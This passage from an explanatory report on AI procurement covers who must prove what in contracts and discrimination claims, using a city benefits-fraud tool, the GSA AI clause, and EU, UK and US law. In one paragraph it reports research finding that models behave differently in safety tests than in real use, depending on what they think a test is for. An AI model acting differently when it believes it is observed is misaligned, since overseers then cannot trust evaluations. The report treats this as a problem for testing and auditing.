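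If the law or the tender puts the burden on the vendor, the vendor pays for testing first and recovers the cost through its price. This favours large companies, which can spread the cost of one test over many customers. It also creates a conflict of interest when the vendor hires the auditor, since an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives to them.

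If the buyer pays for the test, the conflict of interest shrinks, but dozens of cities may pay for the same test. TAIRC suggests that smaller agencies share evaluation infrastructure or make the vendor support the testing. Sharing requires someone to write down what worked. TAIRC cites an April 2026 US Government Accountability Office review of 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, which found that none of the agencies was yet collecting such lessons systematically. TAIRC also warns that an independent tester can still choose the wrong measure or an unrepresentative set of claims.

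For the benefits tool, it would be sensible for bidders to pay for a common test of 2,000 claims, run by an auditor the city chooses, and for the city to pay for the officers' time. Bidders would then compete on the same claims, and none could pick the auditor.

### Where good results mislead

Next year's claims will always differ somewhat from the test claims, because rents rise, benefit rules change, and tenants learn which documents attract attention. A trial run on current claims reduces this difference but cannot remove it. Even if a tool flags both groups equally, staff can still treat them unequally by investigating one group's flags more aggressively. New York's rules do not settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or also the decision process around it.

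Query tests are guaranteed to reflect how a points formula would behave in practice, but not how a frontier model would. Cen and Alur (2024) claimed this guarantee for AI systems generally. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and what a model thought the test was for mattered more than being told it was a test.

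To test a benefits tool, the city should make test claims indistinguishable from real ones, which it can do better than any developer because it has the real ones. It should also keep sampling claims after launch. If officers check 20 randomly chosen unflagged claims a week, the city will have checked about 1,000 in a year and will have its first unbiased estimate of what the tool misses.

### Arguing for safety as a whole

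No single test can establish that the tool is safe, so some engineers would ask the vendor for a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

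For the benefits tool, the main conclusion might be that no tenant loses payments because of an error by the tool. Three narrower points could support it: the tool flags disabled tenants at nearly the same rate as others, payments continue until an officer finds her own evidence, and the city would notice a changed model within a week. The 2,000 claims support the first point only weakly. But if the second is well supported, the conclusion depends less on the first, and the city may not have to find 17,300 claims. The bidder must also state its assumptions, including those that only the city can meet. This kind of argument can cover one-in-a-million failures that testing cannot detect, for instance by showing that the tool cannot stop a payment.

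The main objection is that people who write a safety case know the conclusion before they start, so they look for evidence to support it. A long, well-organised document can then persuade a reader who lacks the expertise to see what is missing. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined their work.

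A test is less vulnerable to this, since a bidder who expects to pass can still get a bad score. The city should therefore use a safety case to organise test results, never to replace them. It could also give a second expert a fixed fee and two weeks to find flaws in the argument, with the same access to the tool that the bidder's testers had. The bidder would have to answer each objection with evidence, and any it could not answer would count against the bid.

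## Writing the burden of proof into the contract

A bidder's answers bind it only if the city puts them in the contract. Suppose the reseller promised during the tender that its tool treats disabled tenants fairly, but the signed contract mentions only "industry-leading AI". The city would have only a sales claim to rely on. Even if the contract included the promise, the party that alleges a breach normally has to prove it. The city would have to show what "fairly" meant, that the tool fell short and what this cost, mostly with evidence that the reseller holds.

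The two parties can agree otherwise. The French Civil Code expressly allows contracts about proof, unless they give one side a presumption the other cannot rebut. English courts have gone further and enforced clauses that make a creditor's certificate conclusive evidence of a debt. But no such agreement binds the applicant, who didn't sign it. Nor can the city transfer its own legal duties, such as the equality duty that South Wales Police breached.

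### How each term moves the burden

A warranty is a promise that something is true of the product, and its wording determines what the buyer must prove. If the reseller warrants that the tool's flag rates for disabled and other tenants will stay within 5 percentage points of each other, the city can prove a breach by counting the tenants flagged in each group. If the reseller warrants only "reasonable efforts" to avoid bias, the same count is weak evidence of a breach, because the city must show that the reseller did less than a careful reseller would have done, and the reseller holds the records of its work.

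A documentation duty puts the burden of production on the reseller. The city need only prove that a test report was due and never arrived. But a missing report rarely causes a measurable loss, so the city may prove the breach and recover nothing. A better term treats any version of the tool without a test report as having failed the test. The reseller should be able to rebut this presumption with a passing result on a new test, but not with a written assurance.

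A right to audit or test the tool helps the city meet its burden of proof but does not shift that burden to the reseller. If the two sides dispute access, the city must show that it asked for something the contract covers and that the reseller refused. The contract should therefore specify that the right covers the tool as the city has configured it, since a right to inspect "records" may yield only invoices. The contract can also require the reseller to repay the cost of any audit that finds a breach.

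If the contract requires the reseller to report model changes it "becomes aware of", the city has to prove both that the model changed and that the reseller knew. The city can avoid having to prove knowledge by making the change itself trigger the duty to report and requiring the reseller to keep a log of model versions.

Acceptance tests shift the burden of proof the most. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the American state law on sales of goods that courts often apply to software, a buyer that has accepted a product must prove any breach it later alleges. Before acceptance, a seller seeking payment must generally show that it delivered what it promised. The acceptance test should therefore cover everything the city wants the reseller to prove, and use enough claims to give a meaningful result. The city should also strike any term that treats its silence, or its first live use of the tool,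 as acceptance.

With an indemnity, the reseller promises to cover the city's losses when someone else makes a claim against the city. The city must show that the indemnity's wording covers the claim and how much the city paid. If the indemnity covers claims "arising from the tool's output", the city does not have to prove that the reseller did anything wrong. If it covers only claims "caused by the reseller's negligence", the city has to prove negligence. A reseller that relies on an exception, such as one for cases where staff ignored its instructions, would normally have to prove that the exception applies.

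A liability cap doesn't change who carries the burden of proof, but it limits what the city can recover by meeting it. Most caps have exceptions, such as fraud, and a city that wants more than the cap must prove that one applies. A low cap also weakens the other terms, because a vendor that can lose very little has less reason to keep good records.

A contract can let the buyer suspend the tool without proving anything, but ending the contract for breach requires proof. In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the government must prove a contractor's default, and the contractor must then prove any excuse. A federal agency that cannot prove default still gets out of the contract, but it must pay as if it had ended the contract for its own convenience. The standard federal terms for commercial purchases also let an agency end a contract if the vendor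 fails, on request, to provide "adequate assurances of future performance". An agency could use this to demand new test results before anyone has been harmed.

### What vendors' standard contracts offer

Vendors' own terms usually leave the buyer with most of the burden. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (2025), Olga Mack reported figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Of the AI vendors it examined, 88% capped their own liability but only 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% warranted that they complied with the relevant regulations, compared with 36% of online software vendors in general. These figures are a rough guide to what a small city would be offered, because TermScout sells its ratings and large buyers can often negotiate better terms than the published ones.

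Lilian Edwards and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), a study of the terms that generative AI providers impose. The providers presented themselves as neutral platforms, like search engines, although their own models produce the content. Developers do advertise indemnities, but the best-known ones cover copyright claims, which are not the benefits office's main worry.

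Contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the city paid £100,000 a year for its tool and then spent £519,000 rechecking 17,300 claims, this cap would limit it to recovering £100,000, even if it proved every element of its case.

### The GSA clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole US government, has tried to set better terms in clause 552.239-7001. It released drafts in March and June 2026 and the final text at the end of September. The final text took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model or a product in which one is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract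 Clause*. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between input and output | A summary, including "decision points" and the reasons for choosing one model over another | Disclosure of intermediate steps, which contractors opposed | A summary of steps the system records, with a warning that it does not faithfully explain the model's reasoning |
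| Documentation | Existing documents on the system's logic, known biases and performance | No duty to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets | Documentation and testing methods on request |
| Truthful, neutral answers | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased-AI principles | Contractor to ensure that the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
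| Government's own tests | At any time, with tools the contractor must provide | Government must disclose the basis for a finding of non-compliance | Tests of the system in use, with "best efforts" from the contractor to provide tools |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days of identifying one | Duty kept, with details clarified | Within seven days of identifying one |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
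| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA weakened its explanation requirement considerably between the March draft and the final text. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required any system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent to summarise its steps from input to output. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that under the final text, the summary covers intermediate actions, the choice of model, the sources retrieved and which human reviewers had access, but only if the system performs and records those functions. If a required capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may use best efforts to develop it and offer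 a stopgap.

The final text describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That is consistent with the experiments on models' written reasons, and it means nobody has to prove why a model reached its result. If a federal agency bought the benefits tool, it might use the summary to show that the tool had read last year's lease instead of this year's, but not that the lease affected the ranking. An agency that copied the summary into a letter to a claimant as the reason for a decision would contradict its own contract.

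The documentation duty has a similar limit. In March, GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation" that demonstrated compliance, including documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". As under Colorado's law, a vendor that had not measured its system would have had no results to hand over. The June draft added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

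*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists no change to the trade-secret protection among the main changes in the final text. The new definitions also protect more of what contractors own, since government-owned outputs now exclude a contractor's background data and other companies' proprietary data. An agency under this clause should expect to learn about a secret system mainly by testing it.

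#### What an agency would have to prove

The quality duty originally required "commercial efforts" to follow the two "Unbiased AI Principles" that OMB memorandum M-26-04 implements. The final text replaces most of this language with "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. So if an agency finds that the benefits tool generated a false income figure for a tenant, it must also prove that the contractor's efforts to prevent such errors were unreasonable to establish a breach.

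In return, the agency can gather its own evidence. The final text lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". According to Zava, the agency can test the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for its users, which is much better than testing a demonstration copy. But a score alone will not win a dispute, so an agency that cares about errors affecting disabled claimants should write a limit on those errors into its order and make exceeding it a breach.

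The seven-day notice covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards, or make outputs less accurate or truthful. The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that never retests its product may never have to report anything. The agency would have to prove when the contractor found out, a difficulty that a version log avoids.

A contractor must also make reasonable efforts to give the agency at least 30 days to try a new major version, or 15 days for a minor one, before the old model is retired. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access. In Zava's current example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. That was 61 days' notice, but a reseller could lawfully wait a week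 before telling its customers.

Suspending a tool requires the least proof. Earlier wording allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", so a contractor could argue that no issue existed or that it had been fixed. GSA dropped those words, so agencies no longer need to have that argument while the tool keeps running. This is probably the clause's most useful term for a technically opaque system, because an agency can act on a suspicion it cannot yet prove.

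Termination for cause still requires proof of default, and the cap then limits one kind of recovery, the cost of decommissioning the system. The cap is 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. If an agency spends $1.6 million on moving its records and returning to manual checks, it bears at least $600,000 itself. If it spends $700,000, the cap makes no difference. Before splitting a purchase, agencies should consider that the cap is based only on the affected order. An agency that bought the same tool through four $1 million orders and terminated only one could recover no more than $250,000 of its decommissioning costs.

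### Who answers for the developer

Most of the industry's objections concerned responsibility for other companies' models. The March draft made the contractor responsible for any AI provider it used. In June, GSA divided the supply chain into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and required the contractor to get an attestation from each, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties could apply to companies with no direct government contract.

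The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) makes the fullest case for resellers. The coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, argued that most contractors only integrate or use a model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality or force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. The June draft also required contractors to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules, which developers typically do not tell their customers. The coalition asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability if they failed to comply because a developer refused to cooperate.

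Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia objected that the draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who might never receive any government data, and would then shut them out because they could not comply. The contractors' association PSC (2026) likewise called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

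GSA accepted much of this. Duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. The contractor shows that it has complied by providing the subcontractors' attestations, the terms it passed down and records of its own checks. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours. If the benefits tool sent each claim to the developer's servers, the developer would probably count as a subcontractor, but if the reseller ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's publisher would not.

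The change matters for proof because most of the contractor's evidence is now about its own diligence. A reseller could show that it asked the developer good questions, followed up and recorded the refusals. The agency might still know nothing about the model and would have trouble proving that the reseller was at fault. There is no explicit safe harbour of the kind the coalition wanted, but a reseller with extensive records of unanswered requests may come close to having one.

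Civil-liberties groups had different worries. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement but thought an administration could still stretch its wording for political ends. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A vendor would have the same problem, since it cannot assemble evidence that it meets an undefined standard.

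### Whether commercial buying rules prevent disclosure

Goodwin and Salem argue that the usual way of buying AI leaves US agencies unable to compel disclosure. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers products that companies also sell to the public. Congress told agencies in 1994 to prefer such products, and Part 12 makes them cheaper to buy by adopting the market's customary terms. Under its long-standing rule on software, agencies should generally not require technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, and AI vendors customarily give very little. On this argument, an agency that classifies a benefits tool as a commercial product has already given up its right to ask how the tool works by the time negotiations start.

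The argument explains much of why agencies know so little, and the industry's comments support it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement criticised the June draft because it departed from common commercial practice. Palantir told GSA to withdraw the draft, arguing in part that GSA had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government.

Part 12 allows agencies to tailor its terms, and to depart from commercial practice if they obtain a waiver. GSA's final text takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting terms, so at least one agency believes it can impose disclosure duties on commercial AI. Commercial practice also changes. Leading developers now routinely publish system cards, so an agency that requests one is hardly asking for anything unusual.

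The standard commercial terms also protect buyers better than their reputation suggests. They let the government inspect or test what it receives, and they include a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, which private vendors often disclaim. An agency that described the purpose as "ranking claims so that officers find more fraud than a points formula would" could therefore complain if the tool did no better than the formula. The agency would still have to prove that the tool fell short, and the same terms generally exclude consequential damages.

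None of these replies gives an agency a right to the training data or the developer's private test results. Goodwin and Salem's argument is strongest on this point and weaker on error rates, which an agency can measure itself if the contract gives it access and time. An agency should use Part 12 for a tool it can test, but think carefully before using Part 12 for a tool whose safety depends on information only the developer has.

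### Model terms from Amsterdam, the EU, Britain and Australia

European cities were drafting AI clauses well before GSA. In 2018, Amsterdam produced standard terms for algorithmic systems that separated three kinds of information. Procedural transparency covers the choices and data behind a system. Technical transparency gives an auditor confidential access to the system's workings, including the code, so a vendor can show the auditor a trade secret without revealing it to competitors. Explainability means that the supplier helps the city tell a resident how the system reached a result about her.

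The EU's model contractual clauses grew out of Amsterdam's. A European Commission network of public buyers published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems, a lighter set for others and a commentary. The full set turns the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, oversight and accuracy into promises by the supplier to the buyer. The EU has postponed the statutory duties until December 2027, but a city that used the clauses today could enforce the promises as contract terms and would receive the documentation directly instead of leaving it to a regulator.

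The supplier must also help the public body explain individual results by identifying the key factors and what change to the input would have produced a different result. A reseller of a frontier-model tool can find such a change by rerunning the claim with altered details. It cannot guarantee that it has identified the key factors, because different attribution methods may name different ones. A city using the EU clauses should ask bidders how they would meet this duty, and amend it if they can meet it only in part. Otherwise every supplier will breach it, and the city will be tempted to accept invented explanations as compliance.

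The EU clauses are a schedule to a larger contract, and they leave out acceptance, payment and liability. A buyer that attaches them to a vendor's standard terms could get a long list of vendor duties but find the vendor's liability capped at one year's fees.

British central guidance concentrates on disclosure. Procurement Policy Note 017, from 2025, offers buyers optional questions about whether bidders use AI to write their bids and to deliver the service. For firmer terms, a council can adapt the sample AI clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, an association of technology lawyers. Under the Procurement Act 2023, buyers must also set at least three key performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million and publish how the supplier performs against them. A council could make the gap in flag rates between disabled and other tenants one of these indicators, and the supplier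 would then have to defend its figure in public.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency issued a second version of its model clauses in 2025, with separate terms for contractors that use AI to do a job and vendors that sell AI systems. The contractor must tell the buyer about its use of AI and stays responsible for the quality of the work, while the vendor has further duties on matters such as testing, monitoring and records. The distinction would help a city whose consultants run its claims through a chatbot without telling it, because the city would not have bought that use of AI through an AI tender.

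### An allocation for the benefits tool

The city could put the following page at the front of its contract with the reseller. It assigns the burden of proving each disputed fact to the party best placed to know it, and states what happens if the evidence is missing.

| Claim | Who proves it | Evidence | When | If not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds clearly more fraud than a points formula | Reseller | A run on the city's past claims, which the city scores | Before acceptance | City rejects the tool and pays nothing |
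| Flag rates for disabled and other tenants differ by less than 5 points | Reseller | The common test, with the whole 95% interval inside the limit | Before acceptance, then yearly | No launch, or suspension until the tool passes |
| The version in use is the version that passed | Reseller | Version log and the developer's notices | Within seven days of any change | City treats the version as untested, and reseller pays for a new test |
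| The reseller has disclosed its instructions, its definition of risk and the faults it knows of | Reseller | The documents themselves | At signing and after each revision | Breach, with no excuse for secrecy |
| The reseller has asked the developer about the model's limits | Reseller | Its questions and the developer's replies | At signing and at each change of model | Breach |
| The developer has answered | Nobody | The reply, if there is one | The same | No damages, but city may suspend payment and leave without a fee |
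| An officer found her own evidence before stopping payments | City | The case file | At each decision | City restores the payments and bears the cost |
| Staff followed the instructions and entered correct data | City | Logs and training records | When the city blames the tool for an error | Reseller owes nothing for that error |
| A tenant's claim arose from the tool's output | City | Logs, the claim and proof of what it paid | When the city asks for indemnity | City bears the loss |
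| Leaving the contract cost a certain amount | City | Invoices and staff hours | Within 90 days of termination for cause | City recovers only what it can show, up to 25% of the price |

The city carries the burden of proof in four of the ten rows. If the reseller had to prove everything, bidders would raise their prices to cover the risk of careless city staff, and the reseller cannot know whether an officer opened the lease. The row on staff instructions also gives the city a reason to keep the tool's logs longer than the law requires.

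The reseller will probably resist the second row most, since a tool within the limit can still fail a small test. If the first result is inconclusive, the city could offer to test more claims at shared cost and, in the meantime, to launch the tool only for claims an officer has already picked at random. The city should not offer to reverse the burden of proof, because it would then have to use the tool on tenants until it had collected enough evidence against the tool.

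The cap in the last row is GSA's, and the city should apply it only to the costs of leaving. If the same 25% also limited the indemnity, one expensive claim could use up the reseller's whole liability. The contract would avoid this by setting a separate, higher limit for tenants' claims, backed by insurance that the reseller must show the city at signing. Tenants can still sue the city for the full amount regardless of the contract.

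The two rows about the developer are a compromise between the safe harbour that contractors wanted and the strict responsibility in GSA's March draft. Suppose the reseller asks whether the developer has tested its model for bias against disabled people, and the developer never replies. A full safe harbour would leave the city paying for a tool that nobody will answer questions about. Strict responsibility would make the reseller pay damages because another company didn't answer, and small resellers might stop bidding. Under the city's page, the reseller owes no damages if it asked, but the missing answer still counts against the tool, so the city can switch it off, stop paying and end the contract.

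If the reseller cannot get the developer to promise cooperation before bidding, it should list the unanswered questions in its tender so that the city can decide whether to sign without the answers. A developer may ignore one city's reseller, but it will find it harder to ignore repeated questions from resellers who lose contracts when they can't answer them. Until then, the city can reduce its dependence on a single developer by choosing a reseller whose tool runs on more than one developer's model, and by repeating the acceptance test on the alternative model before it has to switch.

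## Who must prove what in a discrimination claim

The contract with the reseller doesn't bind the applicant, so if she sues for discrimination, equality law decides who must prove what. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages her group without a good enough reason. For either claim, she needs to know how the tool treats other people. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. A rejected customer cannot see whether the system refuses an unusual share of women, even if she knows a machine made the decision.

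Under the ordinary rule, such a claimant would lose for lack of evidence. European and American law have both moved part of the burden to the defendant, but at different stages of the case and for different kinds of claim.

### The shared burden in EU law

The EU's equality directives divide the burden of proof into two stages. The claimant must first establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that it did not discriminate. Producing some contrary evidence isn't enough, so the second stage is closer to the Morgan theory of presumptions than to the Thayer theory. In *Proving discrimination*, Mealha (2026) breaks the first stage into a protected characteristic, worse treatment or effects, and an apparent causal link between them.

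The rule comes from a case about a pay system that employees could not understand. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, added individual supplements to basic pay for mobility, training and length of service. A union acting for two women showed that, across 157 employees, men in the women's wage groups earned about 7% more on average than women. The two women could not tell which supplements caused the difference. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled that an employer must prove that its pay system does not discriminate if the system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, according to Úřad vlády ČR's *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a Czech government summary of the case.

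The court also considered how an employer could justify each supplement if it systematically disadvantaged women. Danfoss could justify rewarding training, or willingness to work varying hours in different places, by showing that these mattered for the employee's specific tasks. It could reward length of service without special justification. But if it used "mobility" to reward the quality of someone's work, it could not justify the supplement, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

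Galina Meister, who was born in Russia in 1961 and held a degree in systems engineering, applied twice to a German company, Speech Design, for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She asked to see the file of the person it hired. In *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to see the file, but that an employer's refusal to give any access to information may be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design had not interviewed her even though it did not dispute her expertise.

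*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) takes the stronger view that a refusal to supply relevant information can by itself establish a prima facie case. But the German Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's own claim in 2013, after deciding that the company's silence did not justify a presumption in the circumstances.

A later ruling, *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), may help claimants more. A researcher at an Austrian university challenged rules on fixed-term contracts that she said disadvantaged women. The Court of Justice held that she could use general figures about the labour market if specific statistics about the affected workers were unavailable to her or hard for her to get. A tenant might likewise rely on published tests of similar tools, although a court would probably give these less weight than figures for her own city.

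### Applying Danfoss to a tool nobody can explain

The applicant is in much the same position as the women at Danfoss, since she can see her result but not what produced it. Xenidis (2024), in *When computers say no*, presents *Danfoss* as a counterweight to *Meister* for people who suspect algorithmic bias. But the Danish union already had wage figures, while the applicant does not know how often the tool flags other tenants. *Teaching fairness to artificial intelligence* concludes that victims cannot prove their case without access to the data and the models. That seems too pessimistic about the need for the models, because a count of flagged claims in each group is enough to reveal a gap, but the city holds those counts too.

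The city could argue that its tool is not "totally" lacking in transparency because it has published the reseller's instructions and the error rates. A court might well agree. The applicant could not then rely on *Danfoss*, but the published error rates could give her the evidence she needs for the first stage.

*Danfoss* fits AI systems less well once the burden has shifted to the employer. The court expected that an employer would have to describe how it applied its criteria and would "thus be forced to make his system of pay transparent", a passage Salamon quotes in training slides on discrimination law. Danfoss could give that description because its own managers had set the pay supplements, but no one can give one for a frontier model. *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* argues that in indirect discrimination cases, opacity causes problems mainly at this stage, and Xenidis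 also warns that respondents may struggle to rebut a prima facie case about a black box.

The directives require the respondent to prove that it did not discriminate, but not to explain how its system works. A court could still decide that anyone who uses an opaque system loses as soon as a claimant shows a gap, but the directives do not require that. The city could try to prove that it did not discriminate with a large test that finds no meaningful gap, or by showing that the tool catches far more fraud than any fairer method. If the city never tested the tool, it has no evidence to offer. On this reading of *Danfoss*, buyers could use opaque systems but would be penalised for failing to test them.

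European courts have already counted opacity against the organisations responsible for it. A Dutch project called GALOP II used a risk model to choose which homes to visit when looking for benefit fraud. One benefit claimant said that officials had selected him for discriminatory reasons. The country's highest court for social-security cases could not check this, because the authorities had not revealed how the model selected addresses. Although the claimant had no statistics, the court ruled that the authorities had failed to refute his suspicion and that the visits were unlawful. The court applied human-rights law rather than the equality directives, and the authorities might have been able to explain their method if they had tried. Even so, this is the closest European precedent for the benefits tool.

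A court in Bologna reached a similar result in December 2020. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly on whether they turned up for sessions they had booked, without asking whether an absent rider had been on strike. The company never explained exactly how it calculated the ranking, which kept the judge from examining the system more closely. But the burden of proof had already shifted to Deliveroo, so it lost.

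Neither case involved a model that its developer could not explain. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, calls for rethinking how presumptions of discrimination should apply to AI. She also describes how a claimant who lacks evidence might get it. If the documents required by the AI Act don't show whether a high-risk system breaches fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the regulator to organise a test of the system. The claimant could then use the results, if the equality body agreed to help and the Act's postponed duties had taken effect.

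Xenidis also points to a French case that could bring clearer rules. Fifteen organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule on the fraud scores that the family-benefits agency CNAF gives to claimants. Campaigners who had requested the code received only past versions and a redacted list of variables. The organisations want the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the Court of Justice, which has yet to apply its rules on direct and indirect discrimination to an algorithm of this kind.

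### What a British claimant must show first

Britain's version of the shared burden is in section 136 of the Equality Act 2010. If there are facts from which a court could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that someone broke the Act, the court must rule against that person unless they show that they did not. This wording suits claims about opaque tools, because a city that cannot explain a ranking may have no other explanation to offer. But the applicant must still prove the facts from which the court could find a breach.

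For indirect discrimination, she must identify a "provision, criterion or practice" and show that it disadvantages both her and her group. The city's practice of checking the claims that its tool ranks highest would probably qualify. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), statistics will probably be essential in such cases, although British courts are flexible about how large or certain a disparity must be.

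*Essop v Home Office* (2017) is the most helpful British decision for a tenant. The Home Office required staff to pass a skills test before promotion. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the disparity. They needed to show that the test disadvantaged their group and that they had failed it. The Home Office could respond that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. A tenant therefore doesn't need to know why the tool flags disabled people more often.

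*Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) is less encouraging. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at Royal Mail. The company called none of the decision-makers as witnesses. The Supreme Court ruled that he still had to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. It also ruled that the tribunal had been entitled to draw no conclusion from the missing witnesses, so a British court may hold a city's silence against it but doesn't have to.

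Before 2014, British claimants could send the respondent a formal questionnaire, and a court could draw an inference if the respondent answered evasively or took longer than eight weeks. Parliament repealed that procedure to reduce the burden on business. Claimants can still ask questions, but the Act no longer sets a deadline for answers.

### The three steps of an American disparate-impact case

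Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, divides the burden differently. An employee must first prove that the employer uses a "particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the employee can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

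These are burdens of persuasion. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court left the second burden with employees and required them to link the disparity to specific practices. Congress moved the second burden to employers in 1991 and kept the requirement to identify a practice, but added an exception. If an employee proves that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

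This helps a claimant who faces an opaque tool. An employer might argue that she should say which of the tool's inputs causes the disparity, such as a gap in employment or the wording of a CV. If the model combines thousands of signals and even its developer admits it can't say what each contributes, she can use that admission to show that the elements are inseparable. The memorandum that Congress adopted as the provision's official history gives the simpler example of height and weight requirements that together measure strength. The same idea fits a language model that reads a whole CV at once.

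To use the exception, the claimant has to prove that the elements are inseparable, but a hiring process often has several separate stages. If an automated filter rejects half the candidates and a manager interviews the rest, a court could expect her to measure the effect of each stage. She may not need the exception if the court accepts the tool itself as the practice she is challenging.

At the second step, an employer can defend an opaque tool without explaining it. Employers have long justified employment tests with evidence that high scorers later do the job better, and similar evidence could support an AI score. But the employer needs records of how its own staff performed, and few exist for a new tool. At the third step, the claimant needs an alternative. She could propose a simple formula if it selects good employees almost as well as the tool does, but she will probably need the employer's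 data to test it.

### Federal enforcement after the 2025 order

On 23 April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil-rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on the theory by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination by recipients of federal money. In January 2026 the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion and the plan to rescind the hiring guidelines, both described in the discussion of testing, are part of the same move away from disparate impact.

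Title VII still contains the three-step test, and an employee can still sue after she complains to the EEOC and receives notice that she may go to court. But she will have to find her own lawyer and statistician, because the EEOC will no longer investigate disparate impact for her.

The retreat from enforcement does more damage to claims about public benefits. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. That left enforcement to the government, so the rules give most claimants little protection once agencies stop enforcing them.

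State law fills some of the gaps. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees or applicants. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover housing as well as employment. California has said the most about what evidence matters when an employer uses an automated system.

### California's rules on automated hiring

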